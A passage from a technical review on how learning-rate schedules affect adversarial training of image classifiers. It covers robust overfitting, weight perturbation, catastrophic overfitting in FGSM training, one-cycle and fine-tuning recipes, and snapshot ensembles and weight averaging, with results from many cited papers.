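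Still, there is probably no sharp threshold. The one-cycle rate is also below 0.042 for the first 16 epochs, when the gap is small, so a low rate isn't sufficient. Rice and colleagues saw overfitting in a run whose rate stayed at 0.05 after the cut. The 10-point line is also arbitrary, and because a gap takes time to build up, it must have started growing when the learning rate was somewhat higher than when it passed 10 points. A safer conclusion is that on CIFAR-10, once a network has trained for a while, overfitting becomes much faster as the rate falls through a few hundredths.

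### Flattening the landscape on purpose

To test whether sharpness matters, Wu, Xia and Wang changed training so that it favours flat regions. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), minimises the loss at the worst nearby weights as well as on the worst nearby images:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta+v,\;x_i',\;y_i)$$

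Here v is the change to the weights, and γ limits its size in each layer l relative to that layer's weights. Each update has four steps:

1. Attack the images with PGD.
2. Move the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss on the attacked images.
3. Compute the gradient at these shifted weights.
4. Return to the original weights and apply the SGD update with that gradient.

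This adds about 8% to training time. The table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, averaged over five runs with piecewise decay.

| Dataset | Standard, best | Standard, final | AWP, best | AWP, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 44.4% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.2% | 20.8% | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| SVHN | 53.4% | 44.5% | 59.1% | 55.9% |

On CIFAR-10, AWP reduced the loss of robustness after the peak from 8.4 points to 0.7, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate doesn't have to cause severe robust overfitting. AWP also lowered clean accuracy at the best checkpoint by 3.6 points. On a Wide ResNet, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.6% to 54.0% at the best checkpoint.

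This intervention is stronger evidence than the plots, but it doesn't isolate flatness, because AWP also makes the training images harder to fit. When Wu, Xia and Wang used random weight changes instead, they needed changes as large as the weights to get a landscape about as flat as AWP's. Training robustness then fell severely, and test robustness fell too. Early stopping gave the flattest landscape of the methods they compared, but not the highest test robustness, because training robustness had reached only about 60%. A flat landscape seems to go with a small gap between training and test robustness, which is useful only if training robustness is high.

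### Flatness across many models

In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele compared many training methods. Their main measure of flatness is the average rise in adversarial test loss when each layer's weights change randomly by up to half the norm of that layer's weights. A smaller rise means a flatter landscape. Across models, this measure had a correlation of 0.85 with adversarial test loss. The correlation was only 0.54 when they measured the rise in the worst direction instead of random ones, even though AWP works by flattening the worst direction.

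A ResNet-18 trained for 150 epochs with piecewise decay performed best at epoch 60, when the learning rate first dropped. After that, flatness and test loss worsened together.

One of their comparisons was between a cyclic schedule and piecewise decay. The final network from the cyclic schedule had 46.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 37.2% from piecewise decay. Its loss also rose less under random weight changes, by 0.35 compared with 1.21 for the piecewise network. With early stopping, however, the two schedules reached 46.4% and 45.4%, a difference within sampling error because they attacked only 1,000 test images. Liu's comparison under AutoAttack also found a large advantage for one-cycle at the final checkpoint but none at the best checkpoint.

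The correlation of 0.85 may overstate the importance of flatness. A very confident network has a high loss on its mistakes, and that loss can change quickly when the weights move, so confidence alone could produce part of the correlation. Label smoothing, which makes networks less confident, nearly halved the rise in loss, to 0.65, but improved final robust accuracy by only 1.6 points.

Stutz and colleagues found no correlation between the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and robustness across their models. Rescaling their baseline network's weights changed this eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness. Comparing eigenvalues between networks can therefore be misleading. Changes within a single run are easier to interpret, although the size of the weights can change there too.

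### Gradients and curvature after a cut

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, tracked the length of the gradient and the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues). With piecewise decay, the gradient length stayed nearly constant until the learning rate fell, then grew unevenly until the end of training. This agrees with Dabouei and colleagues' finding that per-example gradients grow after a learning-rate cut. With cosine decay, the curves were smoother, but the same growth and overfitting followed. The schedule affected only how long the stable period lasted.

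Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, estimated the 20 largest Hessian eigenvalues and the variance of the gradient noise in the same directions after every epoch. In adversarial training, both stayed small while the learning rate was 0.1. Between epochs 100 and 150, when the rate was 0.01, the top eigenvalues rose about fourfold and the noise variance doubled. The eigenvalues kept rising after the rate was cut to 0.001. In ordinary training, they also rose at 0.01 but dropped almost to zero after the cut to 0.001.

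Xu and Zhang connect the rise to the stability limit on curvature. With momentum, the two cuts raise that limit from 38 to 380 and then to 3,800. Their explanation of why robust accuracy first jumps and then declines is a version of the settling argument. If λ is the curvature, γ the gradient-noise variance, κ the momentum setting and σ² the resulting variance of the weights, the noise adds half of this quantity to the loss:

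$$\lambda\sigma^2=\frac{\eta\,\gamma}{(1-\kappa)\left(2-\dfrac{\eta\lambda}{1+\kappa}\right)}$$

Cutting the learning rate η tenfold reduces the added loss at least tenfold, which would account for the jump. The added loss rises again as γ and λ grow, and this is the proposed explanation for the later decline. The formula can explain the direction of the decline but probably not its full size, because with γ doubled and λ quadrupled, it puts the added loss at epoch 150 at no more than a fifth of its value before the cut.

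Something other than the stability limit may be holding curvature down before the cut, too. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) trained four kinds of network with full-batch gradient descent at constant rates. In ordinary training, sharpness usually rose to about 2/η and stayed there, as Cohen and colleagues had found. In adversarial training, it rose at first, then drifted well below that level. Random changes to the images did not have this effect. For a model with two weights and an attack budget c, they prove that the final sharpness is at most of order η + c², compared with nearly 2/η without an attack.

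If sharpness is already far below the stability limit, raising the limit shouldn't make sharpness increase. Feng and Paudice used a squared-error loss without random batches and kept the learning rate constant, so their results don't contradict the rise that Xu and Zhang measured after a rate cut, but do make the stability limit a less convincing explanation for it.

Sharpness also increases after the learning rate falls in training without adversarial examples. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports this in the pretraining of five language models, using an indirect measure of sharpness. Sharpening alone therefore can't explain why adversarial training overfits so much more than ordinary training.

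### Adversarial training as a game

Wang, Li and colleagues propose a different explanation in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*. They treat adversarial training as a game between PGD, the attacker, and SGD, the trainer. Their account relies on non-robust features, patterns that help to predict the class of ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse. It goes as follows:

1. While the rate is high, PGD can make the network mistake many training dogs for cats by adding faint patterns typical of cats. SGD's steps are too coarse to fit all these altered images, so robust accuracy stays level.
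2. When the rate falls, SGD can make finer adjustments and learns to label the altered images as dogs. PGD has the same budget as before and now fails more often on training images.
3. The network has now learned a false rule, that some cat patterns are evidence of a dog.
4. This rule doesn't help with new images. It also makes a test image of a cat easier to attack, because adding more cat patterns can now push the prediction towards "dog".

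To test the second step, Wang and colleagues collected attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and gave them to later checkpoints. Without cuts in the learning rate, the network still classified fewer than 25% of them correctly after epoch 150. With the cuts, it classified most of them correctly.

The fourth step predicts that if the network often mistook training dogs for cats before the learning-rate cut, it should more often mistake test cats for dogs afterwards. The researchers found this reversed pattern across pairs of classes. It strengthened after the cut and was almost absent in a run without one. It also appeared with cosine and linear decay.

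These tests compare runs with and without a cut in the learning rate, so they show that the cut changes what the network memorises, but they don't prove that the memorised patterns cause the loss of robustness. A more direct experiment added faint, class-related patterns to the training images and continued training for ten epochs. Stronger patterns led to lower robust test accuracy, and the effect was much larger when the learning rate had fallen. This supports the idea that memorised patterns cause the loss, although the added patterns were artificial.

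### Changing the size of the cut

Wang and colleagues also varied the schedule. At a constant rate of 0.1, robust overfitting did not appear even after 1,000 epochs. When they cut the rate, overfitting followed immediately, whichever epoch they chose. This is the clearest evidence that the fall in the rate triggers the overfitting on CIFAR-10. They also varied the size of the cut at epoch 100, dividing the rate by factors from 1 (no cut) to 20. Larger cuts made the overfitting steadily worse, with no sign of a sharp threshold.

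In another experiment they kept the schedule fixed and varied the perturbation budget used in training from 0 to 20/255. Overfitting was worst at around 10/255 and milder on either side. Their account predicts this, since a weak attack leaves little to memorise and a very strong one produces images that the network can't fit even with small steps. A simpler possibility at large budgets is that the network never becomes very robust and so has less robustness to lose. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports milder overfitting at 2/255 than at larger budgets up to 8/255, but doesn't cover the larger budgets where the trend reverses.

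The obvious remedy is to reduce the learning rate by less. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All four results use weight averaging.

| Factor of the cut | Rate after the first cut | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 49.9% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.067 | 50.8% | 50.6% |
| 1.3 | 0.077 | 50.8% | 50.8% |

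Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 1.5 instead of 10 raises final robust accuracy by 6.8 points and almost eliminates the decline, but it improves the best checkpoint by only 0.9 points. Weight averaging probably matters here, because it removes much of the noise that a high learning rate leaves in the weights. In Rice and colleagues' runs without averaging, cutting the rate to 0.05 instead of the usual 0.01 made the best checkpoint 2.6 points worse.

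Wang and colleagues' full method, ReBAT, combines the smaller cut with an extra loss term that keeps the network's predictions close to those of its weight-averaged copy. With a cut by a factor of 1.5, it reached 51.1% robust accuracy at the best checkpoint and 51.2% at the final one. The extra term adds 0.6 points to the final result, far less than the schedule change adds. Robust accuracy on training images ended at about 65%, compared with over 80% for standard adversarial training, so the method does limit how closely the network fits its training attacks. A version with a stronger attack after the cut gained another 0.2 to 0.4 points of robust accuracy but lost about three points of clean accuracy.

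They also tested whether a gradual fall worked as well as a small one. The modified cosine and linear schedules held the rate at 0.1 until epoch 100, then lowered it smoothly to 0.01 at epoch 150 and 0.001 at epoch 200. With weight averaging, the best checkpoints reached 50.6% and 50.7%, slightly above the 49.9% from piecewise decay. The final checkpoints fell to 44.1% and 44.6%, almost as low as with sudden cuts. Adding the extra loss term raised the final checkpoints to 49.8% and 49.6%. In these experiments, how far the rate fell mattered much more for the final network than how suddenly it fell.

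### Other explanations for the overfitting

Yu and colleagues' explanation is that the network starts memorising misleading labels after the learning rate falls. For example, an attacked dog image keeps the label "dog" with complete certainty, even though the perturbation has made it look partly like a cat to the network. Gradient length also grows when networks with ordinary training memorise wrong labels, which is suggestive but indirect evidence for this explanation.

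Their intervention replaces each label with a mixture of the original and a running average of the network's own predictions. With piecewise decay unchanged, final robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 40.2% to 50.2%, and the best checkpoint's from 47.7% to 51.2%. The result is also compatible with the flatness explanation, because softer labels discourage extreme confidence, and with the game account, because they push the network less toward fitting every training attack exactly.

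More recent work mostly adds detail to the idea of memorisation. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares test images at the best and final checkpoints. Many of the images that lose robustness between the two still get the right label when unaltered. The network seems to keep the useful features while its decision boundary moves closer to these images, probably because it has memorised noise in the training set. This would explain why clean accuracy can keep rising during robust overfitting.

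*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tests whether the update rule causes the overfitting. Muon, an optimiser that changes the direction of each update as well as its size, made networks robust faster than SGD early in training, but several runs still overfitted later. The overfitting is therefore not unique to SGD, and the paper lists learning-rate decay as one of several contributing factors.

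### Overfitting on SVHN before any cut

Overfitting on SVHN is hard to explain by a fall in the learning rate, because Rice and colleagues saw it before the first cut. Wu, Xia and Wang found the same, with robustness peaking at around epoch 10. They say they used the same training settings as on CIFAR-10, which implies a rate of 0.1. If so, a general threshold near 0.04 is wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, they follow Rice and colleagues' settings, which start at 0.01 on SVHN, and that rate would be consistent with a threshold.

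The flatness account fits the SVHN results better. The loss landscape was still flat at epoch 10 and sharpened as the gap opened, and AWP reduced the later loss of robustness from 8.9 points to 3.3. But the stability limit can't explain when the sharpening began, because the limit doesn't change while the learning rate is constant.

The game account can accommodate SVHN if digits are easy enough for SGD to fit the training attacks at the starting rate. A rate cut would then be one way to tip the balance, but not a necessary one. This extends the theory beyond what Wang and colleagues tested, which was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet. The label account must similarly assume that the network learns the easy examples within a few epochs and then begins to memorise. Training on SVHN at several constant rates, and checking when the network starts to fit its old training attacks,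 would test both accounts.

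## Short training runs: one-cycle schedules and fine-tuning

If robust overfitting builds up while the learning rate is low, a run that spends only a few epochs at low rates should largely avoid it. One-cycle schedules make such runs possible, but researchers first used them in adversarial training to save time. PGD training of a CIFAR-10 classifier could take more than three days on one graphics card, while the best entries in DAWNBench, a competition for training ordinary classifiers quickly and cheaply, took minutes. Wong and colleagues borrowed from those entries the one-cycle schedule and mixed-precision arithmetic, which uses 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers for much of the calculation.

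### The recipe

For a run of N epochs with a maximum learning rate of λ, the rate at epoch t is

$$\eta(t)=\begin{cases}2\lambda t/N & \text{if } t\le N/2\\ 2\lambda (N-t)/N & \text{if } t>N/2\end{cases}$$

The highest λ that did not cause divergence was 0.2 for FGSM and PGD, and 0.04 for "free" adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues introduced the "free" method in 2019. It uses each batch several times in a row and gets the gradients for both the perturbation and the weights from a single backward pass.

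For each method, Wong and colleagues tried many values of N to find the shortest run that ended with 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD. They also timed the older recipes on their own hardware, and the last two rows of the table give those results.

| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start, one-cycle | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |
| Seven-step PGD, one-cycle | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
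| "Free", one-cycle | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| Seven-step PGD, original recipe | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| "Free", original recipe | 205 | 198 | 674 |

The one-step attack was the paper's main focus, but it explains little of the speed-up. PGD training became 284 times faster without it, and switching from PGD to FGSM made training only another 2.8 times faster. The 45% target also suits FGSM. PGD reached 50.7% in 69 minutes with 40 one-cycle epochs, while FGSM reached 46.1% in 12 minutes with 30 epochs.

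### The schedule's share of the speed-up

The schedule can reduce the number of epochs but not the time each one takes. For PGD training, the number of epochs fell by a factor of about 20 and the time per epoch by a factor of 14. The epochs were faster because of mixed precision and a much smaller network, a ResNet-18 instead of a wide ResNet.

Even the factor of 20 probably overstates the schedule's benefit. The original recipe ran for 205 epochs, but nobody checked how soon it passed 45%. In the training log from Rice and colleagues, a piecewise run reached 52.6% by epoch 64, under a somewhat weaker attack. Compared with that run, the one-cycle schedule reduced the number of epochs by a factor of six at most, and cutting the piecewise run's learning rate earlier might have narrowed the gap further.

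*AccelAT* (2022) offers a cleaner comparison because it changed only the schedule in "free" training of a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Training time roughly halved, with similar accuracy. The schedules it tried included one-cycle, warm restarts, and linear and exponential decay, so much of the saving may come from finishing the decay sooner rather than from raising and then lowering the learning rate. The saving is close to the 2.6-fold drop in epochs that Wong and colleagues found for "free" training.

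On ImageNet, their FGSM recipe reached 43.4% robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255 after 15 epochs, which took 12.1 hours on four graphics cards. "Free" training took 52.2 hours to reach 43.3%, but its clean accuracy was higher, at 64.4% compared with 60.9%. Mixed precision saved the FGSM run only a little time, as it took 14.6 hours without it. Using smaller images for the first 12 epochs saved more. At the speed of the last three epochs, the whole single-precision run would have taken 28.6 hours.

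The short recipe also doesn't suit every method. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, "free" training with the same computation as the FGSM run reached at most 27.8% robust accuracy, compared with 31.1% for the full-length version. Wong and colleagues had not tuned the recipe for "free" training and warned against concluding that the two are incompatible.

### Stopping at the right time

Rice and colleagues compared a short one-cycle run with a long piecewise one, using FGSM with a random start for both. After 50 one-cycle epochs with a peak rate of 0.2, the final network had 46.8% robust accuracy. The 200-epoch piecewise run reached 46.3% at its best checkpoint but fell to 40.2% by the end. The half-point difference between the one-cycle result and the best piecewise checkpoint is too small to matter, but the one-cycle run took a quarter of the epochs and didn't require picking a checkpoint.

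The short run worked because it spent little time at rates of a few hundredths or less, where robust overfitting speeds up. If the 50-epoch schedule peaked two fifths of the way through, like the 200-epoch version, its rate fell below 0.04 only for the last six epochs. The same shape keeps the rate below 0.04 for 24 epochs in a 200-epoch run and 36 in a 300-epoch run, and the piecewise schedule keeps it at 0.01 or less for 100 epochs.

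Choosing the length of the cycle therefore replaces choosing a checkpoint. Rice and colleagues found that too few epochs gave a weaker network and too many brought back robust overfitting. Finding the right length requires a new run for each length tried, whereas a single piecewise run provides a series of checkpoints to compare.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, saw the same pattern with a stabilised form of FGSM. They trained separate networks for 30 to more than 200 epochs. The longer runs ended with slightly lower robust accuracy and slightly higher clean accuracy.

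### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can also fail much more abruptly. In one run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero at around epoch 23. Accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% at the same time, so measuring it alone would have hidden the failure.

FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is close to linear within the budget, so that the gradient at the original image points the right way throughout. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the input gradients at an image x and at a random point x + r within the budget:

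$$\text{alignment}=\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+r)\big)\big]$$

The alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch of the collapse. After that, FGSM's single step no longer produced harmful perturbations, so the network was in effect training on easy examples.

They reproduced the failure in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small random noise. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse.

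Rice and colleagues point out that the collapse, unlike robust overfitting, also shows up on training images under a stronger attack. Wong and colleagues used this to detect the collapse with little compute. They attack one training batch with five-step PGD after each epoch and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops.

The timing differs too. With a 30-epoch cycle and a peak of 0.3, the learning rate at epoch 23 is still about 0.14, well above the level at which robust overfitting usually begins on CIFAR-10. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports 100-epoch one-cycle runs in which plain FGSM collapsed at epochs 19 to 21, when the rate was probably still rising. A falling learning rate is therefore unlikely to be the trigger.

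### The size of the attack step

The FGSM step size α has a strong effect on whether training collapses. With a random start, the perturbation often ends inside the permitted range instead of at its edge. Andriushchenko and Flammarion worked out its typical size per pixel value (the root mean square):

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

The table combines this formula with the results that Wong and colleagues obtained from 30 one-cycle epochs at a budget of 8/255.

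| Start | Step size α | Typical perturbation | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 8.0/255 | 0.0% |
| Random | 8/255 | 6.5/255 | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 7.1/255 | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 8.0/255 | 0.0% |

Both failures have the largest typical perturbation. Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help by making the training attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed instead that random starts help by making the perturbations shorter, and tested this by removing the random start and cutting the step to 7/255. With early stopping, this gave 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for random starts with a step of 10/255 and 36.4% for plain FGSM with the full step, so shorter perturbations explain nearly all of the benefit.

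A step that is safe in a short run can fail in a long one. Rice and colleagues found that a step of 10/255 eventually caused a collapse under the piecewise schedule, so they reduced it to 7/255 for their long run. By the formula, that lowers the typical perturbation from 7.1/255 to 6.2/255.

### Does the schedule prevent the collapse?

The one-cycle schedule appears protective in two sets of experiments on pre-activation ResNet-18s. The middle column of the table comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, and the right column comes from *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024). Both used a budget of 8/255 and tested the networks with 50-step PGD.

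| Training attack | 30 epochs, one-cycle | 200 epochs, piecewise |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.4% | 38.0% |

Run length and schedule shape both differ between the columns, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Andriushchenko and Flammarion favour run length as the explanation, writing that the one-cycle schedule "can work as implicit early stopping". The two-step PGD networks didn't collapse in either case, and their ten-point gap looks like ordinary robust overfitting.

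Short one-cycle runs still collapse if the attack is large enough. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM worked up to a budget of 6/255. Random starts extended this to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. On SVHN, random-start FGSM had no robustness at 8/255 after only 15 epochs with a peak learning rate of 0.05. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) also reports collapses under one-cycle schedules, which on CIFAR-100 affected even a method designed to prevent them.

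*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tested piecewise decay and concluded that the collapse happens regardless of the schedule. Under piecewise decay, plain FGSM began to fail at budgets above 5/255, close to the limit of 6/255 under one-cycle. The schedule and the length of the run seem to matter mainly in borderline cases such as random-start FGSM at 8/255.

The short cycle may also limit robustness. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the risk of collapse forces FGSM training into a schedule that isn't the best for robustness. In its experiment, random-start FGSM was run with 25 seeds under a 100-epoch piecewise schedule, and each run was stopped when it collapsed. Most of these networks were still more robust than those from the one-cycle schedule. If the collapse could be prevented, longer runs with piecewise decay might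 be better.

### Preventing the collapse without changing the schedule

Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss, a method they call GradAlign. With the same 30-epoch schedule and a budget of 16/255, final robust accuracy rose from zero to 28.9%, while ten-step PGD reached 33.2%. At 8/255, where random-start FGSM already worked, accuracy under AutoAttack rose less, from 42.8% to 44.5%. Training with GradAlign was about three times slower than with plain FGSM.

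Researchers have since proposed many remedies that need less computation. *SORA* (2026) describes methods that add more random noise and methods that adapt the attack's step size, in one case separately for each image. N-FGSM, which uses larger random starts and no clipping, did not collapse in the 200-epoch piecewise runs in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* and had 36.8% robust accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that another one-step method did not collapse in 200-epoch runs, but its robustness fell slightly late in training. The paper recommends early stopping and cyclical learning rates to address this decline.

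Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than 20 methods under a single 100-epoch one-cycle schedule, using validation images to choose each checkpoint. On CIFAR-10, random-start FGSM averaged 43.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three seeds, compared with less than one point for most methods. Training probably collapsed early for some seeds, leaving only undertrained checkpoints to choose from. The best one-step method reached 50.1%, compared with 50.5% for PGD training with weight averaging, and took less than half the training time.

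To study how the weights change during a collapse, Pan saved the current weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, the current network's robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's robust accuracy stayed between 44% and 46%. Pan then evaluated networks along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. About three quarters of the robustness disappeared along this line, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, so SGD has almost no gradient to push the weights back.

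Pan's method resets the weights to their running average whenever validation robustness drops sharply. Combined with a training loss designed for the purpose, it prevented collapse in every run and reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Without resets, half of the runs collapsed. The resets didn't prevent collapse in plain FGSM, whose running average eventually drifts too.

This account suggests why run length matters, although Pan didn't vary the schedule. If the drift is a random walk with steps proportional to the learning rate, the expected squared distance grows with the sum of the squared rates. With one term per epoch, that sum is about 0.4 for a 30-epoch one-cycle run peaking at 0.2 and 1.0 for the 200-epoch piecewise run. It would be 2.7 for a 200-epoch one-cycle run with the same peak, so if the random-walk account is right, the one-cycle shape would offer no protection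 at that length.

### Fine-tuning with a slow start and fast decay

Another way to shorten adversarial training is to begin with a network that already classifies ordinary images well. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, did this with only ten epochs of PGD training. (This is Alexander Wong, not the Eric Wong of the one-cycle recipe.) In a workshop version, Jeddi and colleagues give the learning rate at epoch e as

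$$\eta(e)=\begin{cases}0.0001\,e & \text{for } e=1,\dots,5\\ 0.0005/2^{\,e-5} & \text{for } e=6,\dots,10\end{cases}$$

The rate climbs to 0.0005, then halves every epoch and ends at about 0.000016. These values are for the Adam optimiser, so they aren't comparable with the SGD rates above. The slow start should keep the network from forgetting what it learned from ordinary images, and the fast decay should leave little time for overfitting.

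Their evidence for fast decay comes from fine-tuning one pretrained ResNet-18 with six schedules that halved the learning rate at fixed intervals, ranging from 1 to 100 epochs. Longer intervals gave higher robust accuracy on training images and lower robust accuracy on test images. But the interval also changes the total amount of training: if the halving continues long enough, the learning rates summed over all epochs are 100 times as large with a 100-epoch interval as with a one-epoch interval. The experiment is good evidence against long fine-tuning, but it doesn't test the slow start or compare differently shaped schedules whose rates have the same sum.

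The main CIFAR-10 experiment used a wide ResNet with 200 epochs of ordinary pretraining. Fine-tuning gave 88.2% clean accuracy and 51.7% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the original PGD recipe on a slightly deeper network. Pretraining with 500,000 extra images raised robust accuracy to 52.8%, even though fine-tuning used only the standard training set.

The results on other datasets were mixed. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning reached 23.3% robust accuracy, compared with 20.5% for PGD training on the same architecture and 25.9% for "free" training on another network. On ImageNet, at a budget of 2/255, the fine-tuned network had higher clean accuracy than a PGD-trained one (69.5% against 68.0%) but lower robust accuracy (43.0% against 45.0%). A network pretrained on a far larger image collection reached 50.5%, so the starting network can matter more than the fine-tuning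 method.

Jeddi and colleagues report that fine-tuning is eight to ten times faster than full PGD training. Their figure of 486 minutes on CIFAR-10 seems to leave out pretraining, since ordinary training of a similar network took about 750 minutes. With pretraining included, the total would be about 1,240 minutes, a quarter of the roughly 5,000 for PGD training. The eight- to tenfold speedup applies only if a suitable pretrained network already exists.

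Gupta, Dube and Verma, in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, concluded that a fully trained ordinary network is a poor starting point for adversarial training, which seems to contradict this approach. They also began with ordinary images and switched to PGD examples partway through a single run with a piecewise schedule. Switching at an epoch between 55 and 85 worked at least as well as full adversarial training, but switching after the first rate cut at epoch 100 reduced both clean and robust accuracy.

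The learning rate could explain the disagreement. In Gupta and colleagues' late switches, the rate had already fallen and never rose again, so the network could not adapt much to the attacked images. Jeddi and colleagues raised the rate during the first five epochs of fine-tuning. Raising the rate after a late switch would test this explanation, but neither paper reports that experiment.

### Would the gains survive AutoAttack?

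Jeddi and colleagues tested robustness only with 20-step PGD. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, two versions of PGD training scored 2.4 and 3.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD. A similar drop would put the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network at about 48% or 49%. The original PGD network would probably lose a few points as well, so the fine-tuned network could keep much of its six-point advantage.

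But that network is a weak baseline because its training didn't stop early. With early stopping, Rice and colleagues reached 56.8% accuracy under ten-step PGD on a wide ResNet, and Pang and colleagues reached 53.9% under AutoAttack with full-length TRADES training on a somewhat deeper wide ResNet. The fine-tuned network had 51.7% under PGD, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so it would almost certainly trail the TRADES network under AutoAttack, probably by about five points. Its clean accuracy was 2.7 points higher than the TRADES network's.

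## Restarts, model averaging and schedules of attack strength

Training with a periodic learning-rate schedule produces a usable network at the end of each low-rate stage. Researchers have mostly restarted the rate to combine these networks, which makes it hard to tell whether any extra robustness comes from the restarts or from the combining.

### Two ways to combine networks from one run

In a snapshot ensemble, the trainer saves one network per cycle and averages the saved networks' predictions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, divided a run of T updates into M equal cycles with this learning rate at update t:

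$$\eta(t)=\frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{mod}(t-1,\lceil T/M\rceil)}{\lceil T/M\rceil}\right)$$

The schedule is Loshchilov and Hutter's cosine decay with warm restarts, with each cycle starting at η₀. Training takes no more computation than it does for a single network, but classifying an image takes M times as much because all M members of the ensemble must process it. The ensemble works best if its members are individually accurate and make different mistakes. The high rate after each restart moves the weights somewhere new, and the low rate at the end of the cycle makes the next member accurate.

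Weight averaging combines the weights instead, so the result is a single network. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* uses a common version, which updates a running average θ′ after every training step, with τ slightly below 1:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Here a high learning rate can continue until the end of training. In the quadratic valley from the settling argument, a constant rate leaves the loss about ησ²/4 above its minimum. If we average the weights over the last n steps, and n is much larger than 1/(ηa), most of the random errors cancel and the excess loss is only about

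$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2an}$$

With averaging, the excess no longer depends on the learning rate. For a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, averaging over one CIFAR-10 epoch (391 updates) makes the excess about 20 times smaller. Lowering the learning rate to 0.005 would have the same effect.

The errors cancel only if the weights stay around the same minimum. If a restart carries them across a barrier, like those Gotmare and colleagues found in ordinary training, the average could land on the barrier and perform badly. A snapshot ensemble avoids this problem because it averages predictions instead of weights, and it may benefit from a large jump after a restart.

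### Cycling and combining in ordinary training

Huang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with two controls. In one, they took equally spaced snapshots from a run with piecewise decay. In the other, they kept the cycles but started each from new random weights. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images after ordinary training.

| Method | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 |
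|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.5% | 72.0% | 96.3% | 80.8% |
| Snapshots without cycles | 94.5% | 73.0% | 96.2% | 80.7% |
| New weights each cycle | 93.3% | 75.5% | 95.5% | 81.6% |
| Snapshot ensemble, peak rate 0.2 | 94.7% | 75.8% | 96.6% | 82.6% |

The full method did best in all four columns. However, the control without cycles was weak, because two of the ResNet's five snapshots were taken while the learning rate was still 0.1 and the network was not yet accurate. Taking all the snapshots after the rate had fallen would have been fairer. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, starting from new weights gave nearly the same accuracy as restarting from the old ones, so most of that gain probably comes from combining different networks.

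*Improving Adversarial Robustness for Free with Snapshot Ensemble* (Wang, 2021) dropped the cycles and averaged predictions from the last few iterations of a run. It reports that robust accuracy rose by 5% to 30%, with larger gains at higher learning rates, as we would expect if averaging cancels noise. But this is weak evidence about robustness, because Wang trained small networks on unaltered images and attacked them only with FGSM and two-step PGD.

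### Periodic adversarial scheduling

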